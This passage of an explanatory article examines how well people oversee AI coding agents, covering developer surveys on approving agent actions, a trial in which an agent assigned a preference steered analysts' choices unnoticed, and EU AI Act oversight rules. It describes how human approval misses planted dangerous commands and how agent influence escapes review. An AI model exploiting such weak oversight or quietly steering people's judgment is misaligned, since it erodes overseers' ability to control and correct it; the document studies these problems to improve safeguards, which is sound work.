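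The survey covers approving an agent's actions separately from approving its code. The distinction matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

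Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about reviewing actions. Among those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those unaware of one. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high for the aware group after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually.

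These answers describe habits, and approving quickly can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. The sample isn't representative either. The researchers started with 583 responses and discarded almost two thirds as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Still, the survey's results match the tester experiment's on the main point, although the survey used a different method and was run by researchers outside Anthropic.

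It also shows that 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, the most common safeguard. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others would have trouble working out afterwards which action caused a problem.

### Agreeing when there is no right answer

Approving the planted command was clearly wrong. But many decisions people make with agents have no single right answer, and in these cases approval can fail less obviously.

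*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes one example, an October 2026 Anthropic trial in which 50 analysts evaluated a farm advisory programme for a fictional cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each then recommended that the cooperative either expand the programme or close it.

The work involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Another was whether large farms should count for more than small ones. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent argued for that option honestly, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

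The analysts matched the agent's preference on the four choices 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without its influence. They chose a given option about 14% of the time when the agent didn't favour it and 86% of the time when it did, which is the 72-point effect the paper reports.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Its preference at that step moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, the agent has already largely settled the recommendation before someone who reviews only that step sees it.

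When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Any rule that relies on a signed statement that a person has exercised independent judgment has the same problem.

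The analysts didn't necessarily do anything wrong, since both options were reasonable and following a competent assistant can be a good use of time. The technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% done without it. All 50 people in the trial had the agent, so the unaided analyses came from outside the randomized comparison and may not be comparable. But if the gap is even roughly right, taking the agent away would have done far more harm than its influence did.

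The agent's influence matters most when an organisation treats a person's approval as a second opinion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams using that agent could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for confirmation, even though they had all followed one model.

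The trial has several limits. The agent argued for one side more consistently than agents normally do, because Anthropic told it to. The trial used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistics but were new to the subject. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 analysts had started.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which is encouraging, but the analysts mostly accepted its views on questions at least as important. This may be because many of them had not yet formed a view. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The shop owner can reject a plan that calculates discounts wrongly because she knows what her customers should pay, but she has nothing to compare Claude's advice with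 when it recommends one kind of database over another.

Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the person's view before giving their own, or make the best case for each option. The trial didn't test either idea.

### The case for requiring human control

People who want stronger human control can accept this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as users hand over control. If people can't reliably spot a dangerous command when an agent shows it to them, one response is to stop giving agents the power to run such commands. For example, the shop's agent could be blocked from deleting orders, so nobody would have to review that command.

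The disagreement is partly about whether better tools can keep supervision effective as agents become more independent. Anthropic assumes they can and recommends investing in them. Mitchell and colleagues' position doesn't depend on the answer, because an agent that never becomes fully autonomous leaves people with less to supervise.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice, so a developer could require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. If they are right, the habits Anthropic observed in Claude Code result partly from how Anthropic designed it, and so can't settle what the law should require.

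Feng and colleagues' framework has five roles for users, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, while the consultant gives feedback and direction but leaves most of both to the agent. A law that required approval of every action would therefore require one of the less involved forms of supervision, and could leave all the planning to the agent. Feng and colleagues consider the operator role well suited to high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise.

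They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing an agent's behavior and level of autonomy. A hospital could then insist on an agent that works as a collaborator, and wouldn't have to rely on the developer's description.

Approval also has purposes that a test of error-catching doesn't measure. The shop owner may want Claude to ask before it refunds a customer, even if she would always say yes, because it is her money. Approval can establish who is responsible. That is fair only if the person understood the request, so the developers who worry about being blamed for code they don't understand have good reason to object.

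### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranked a shop's job applicants would be covered, but Claude Code repairing the shop's discount function normally would not.

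Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that fit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

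When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The law requires this specific human approval only for a narrow class of decisions with serious consequences, and leaves the method open for others.

This is close to what Anthropic recommends. Anthropic warns against requiring people to approve every action, and Article 14 mostly avoids that kind of rule. Given the evidence from 2026, a harder question for the article is how anyone would establish that oversight is "effective". A company could give its staff a stop button and training on automation bias, and its overseers could still miss 86% of dangerous actions.

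Under the original timetable, Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 therefore took effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026 only if the EU hadn't adopted the postponement by then.

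### Fewer checks or better ones?

The evidence is strong enough to reject routine approval of every action as the main safeguard for coding agents. People approve nearly everything, they missed most of the planted commands, and many say they don't look closely. But the same evidence gives little reason to think that removing prompts would be enough, because people did badly even when they had seen only a few prompts.

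Checks would probably work better if they were rarer and easier to understand. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls in a session and the February study's 0.8% rate of irreversible calls applies. A rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would then produce about one prompt every three sessions, while approving every call would produce 40 prompts per session. Someone would still have to recognise the irreversible actions in advance.

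When a prompt does appear, it could describe the command's effect as well as the command itself. An owner can more easily judge a prompt such as "This will delete 312 orders from the live shop, and there is no backup." The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Those developers may just be more careful, and the researchers list the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

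They also recommend that agents confirm the goal before starting and make mistakes easy to undo. Developers seem to want checks at particular moments. 65% said an agent should pause for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should pause for ambiguous instructions. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 35% of those who answered wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted firm limits on it, and 19% wanted ways to contain or reverse damage.

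Watching and interrupting, which Anthropic favours over approving every action, needs the same scrutiny. Nobody has published a test of how often experienced users would stop a planted dangerous command while watching Claude work. They might do better than people who click through prompts, because they see the action in context. But a command can finish before anyone reads it, and people who run several agents can't watch them all, so they might do worse. Inside Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that employees had begun building tools to help monitor their agents.

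A rule could require results instead of a procedure. Airport security already measures its screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. A regulator could require companies that use agents for risky work to plant harmless test requests, record how many their staff or automatic checks stop, and meet a minimum standard. Companies could then choose between approval, monitoring and automation based on what worked. The standard would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise companies could pass most easily by blocking everything.

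### Who can check the figures?

The approval rates, the tester experiment and the analyst trial all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an August 2026 article, reports AI researchers' complaint that companies release only the usage data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says one of them, Anka Reuel.

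Anthropic concedes that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that these companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. Researchers can study public datasets however they like, but these lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI.

In a pilot in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic names them as Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. The groups could choose their questions, but they worked through Anthropic Insights, the system behind the February study, so they still depended on Anthropic's data and Claude's labels.

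To study approval properly, outside researchers would need records of what each prompt said, how long the user took to respond, what the user decided and whether the action later caused harm. A count of conversation topics doesn't include this information. Companies could publish some of it, such as rejection rates by type of action and number of earlier prompts in the session, without revealing anyone's code.

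The tester experiment needs no private data, so a university could repeat it by hiring developers, giving them any coding agent and changing one prompt. It could also test conditions Anthropic left out: people working on their own projects, clearer prompts, a few important requests instead of dozens of routine ones, and experienced users who watch and interrupt.
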